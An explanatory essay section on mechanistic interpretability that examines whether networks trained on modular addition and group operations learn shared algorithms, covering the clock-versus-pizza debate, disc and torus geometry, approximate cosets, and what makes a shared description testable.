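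Different networks learn different frequencies, much as two dictionaries learn different features. But when n is a prime such as 59, no frequency suits the task better than another. If you multiplied every number by 7, the addition table would still be correct, since 7a + 7b = 7(a + b). The network receives the numbers as arbitrary labels, so this relabelling doesn't change the task it has to learn. Counting in sevens (0, 7, 14, 21 and so on, wrapping around at 59) turns the wave of frequency 17 into the wave of frequency 1. A defender of natural abstractions therefore shouldn't expect networks to agree on frequencies here.

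When n is 66, the wave of frequency 11 depends only on a number's remainder after dividing by 6, so it sorts the numbers into six exact classes. McCracken and colleagues found that networks of every architecture they tested tended to learn frequencies of this kind. This is only a tendency, and the task is artificial, but it suggests that the parts a network learns are less arbitrary when the task favours some parts over others.

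Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had gone further in 2023, proposing that networks learn a single family of algorithms for all groups. A group is a set of operations that you can combine and undo, such as rotations or ways of reordering a list. You can represent a group's operations as matrices in several ways, and then combine two operations by multiplying their matrices. On their account, all the networks used the same general algorithm, but the choice of representations varied with the network's seed. This was an early version of weak universality, in which networks share an algorithm but not its parts.

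Further work soon cast doubt on the recipe itself. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues examined networks trained under the same conditions to combine reorderings of a list, and found that the networks used cosets instead. A coset is a class like those formed by sorting numbers by remainder, such as all the numbers below 66 that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 6.

### A disc, a doughnut and a clock that wasn't there

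*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* leaves open how a particular network combines its two inputs, and the clock and pizza could still differ there. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, compared this step directly. In the first layer after attention, a typical neuron's input (before the nonlinear step) is close to

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

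where φ and ψ are shifts that the neuron learns. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues considered all the neurons of one frequency together. If φ = ψ in every neuron, they prove, the whole group depends only on the sum of the two positions on the circle. These sums fill a disc, which is the pizza. If the two shifts are unrelated, the group keeps both positions separately, which takes four dimensions and forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

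They then downloaded the trained networks Zhong and colleagues had used as examples of the clock and the pizza. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in such a group, and both formed the disc. The clock's neurons, like the pizza's, responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, although Zhong and colleagues had said that only pizzas depend on how far apart a and b are. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two architectures had almost the same distribution of shifts.

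So the networks in the best-known example of two algorithms for one task seem to have all learned the same algorithm. The original researchers compared individual networks using measures designed to separate clocks from pizzas. The similarity became clear only when others grouped the neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole.

A different architecture, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding their vectors, does form a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as agreement, because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. They suggest that universality may mean networks learn either one shared shape or a linear projection of it.

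### Whether any two circuits agree if described loosely enough

A critic can object that this kind of agreement is too easy to find. At the most abstract level, every accurate network computes (a + b) mod 59, and so does a table that lists all 3,481 sums. If defenders can keep moving to a more abstract description until the differences disappear, then finding a shared algorithm isn't evidence for natural abstractions.

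The objection holds for descriptions that fit every accurate network. A useful description must exclude some networks that give the right answers and predict what happens when you interfere with the networks it fits.

The claim about projections passes the first test. In a linear projection of the torus, a given change in a has the same effect whatever b is. In the clock, the effect depends on b. Changing a from 0 to 6 moves the hand down from 12 o'clock to 6 o'clock if b is 0, but left from 3 o'clock to 9 o'clock if b is 3. A network that added angles at this step would therefore have contradicted the claim, and researchers had believed for two years that such networks existed.

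But the claim is still fairly loose. The torus fully encodes the two inputs' positions, so many different summaries count as projections of it. A network with a disc responds weakly when a and b are far apart, while one with a torus responds about equally to all pairs. A defender of natural abstractions should say both that the two networks agree at one level of description and that they differ at a more detailed one.

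Part of McCracken and colleagues' description in terms of cosets is a strong claim, and part of it has no content. They define an approximate coset as a run of numbers that are consecutive when you count in a fixed step, such as 0, 7, 14 and 21. They prove that a first-layer neuron that follows a wave is active only on such a run. With n = 59, there are fewer than 100,000 of these runs among about 6 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of numbers, so the proof rules out almost all of the sets.

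For later layers, the paper proves only that neurons are active on linear combinations of approximate cosets. By itself, this doesn't exclude any pattern of activity. Subtracting a run of three numbers from a run of four that contains it leaves a single number, and you can build any pattern from single numbers.

McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons in later layers with sums of waves, using only the frequencies they had found in the first layer. In ordinary layered networks, accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of settings. For transformers, they also had to include waves that depend directly on a + b in the later layers. There would be no reason to expect a network that had memorised a table to stay accurate after this replacement.

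The description also predicts specific mistakes. Suppose a network uses only frequencies 1 and 17. If you weaken the wave of frequency 17, the network's wrong answers should mostly be off by one, and if you weaken the wave of frequency 1 instead, they should mostly be off by seven. The description "computes (a + b) mod 59" doesn't predict either pattern.

The evidence is thinner for groups in general. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for every group, but they tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' results for reordering lists. The word "coset" describes both cases, but so far nobody has tested a prediction that applies to both.

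Predicting interventions isn't always enough, since each of the XOR network's 159 alignments correctly predicted every intervention on the variables it named. A richer task makes the test harder to pass by luck, but only if researchers limit how they translate a network's activity into the algorithm's variables. If a network merely stored a and b, a translation that could add them would produce their sum even though the network never computed it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues avoid this by allowing only linear projections.

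Bayat Makou and colleagues' conclusion holds up reasonably well by these standards. They claimed that the copying circuits share a mechanism, which predicts that connections found with one set of words would help with others, and the same test failed for the models with two rules. But the copying circuits came from the same models, so this isn't evidence that different networks share a mechanism.

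Researchers have much less evidence about language models from different families. Qwen models and other families use different circuits to compare numbers, and these could implement different algorithms or the same algorithm in different places. All the circuits "compare the numbers" in either case, so that description doesn't show which is true.
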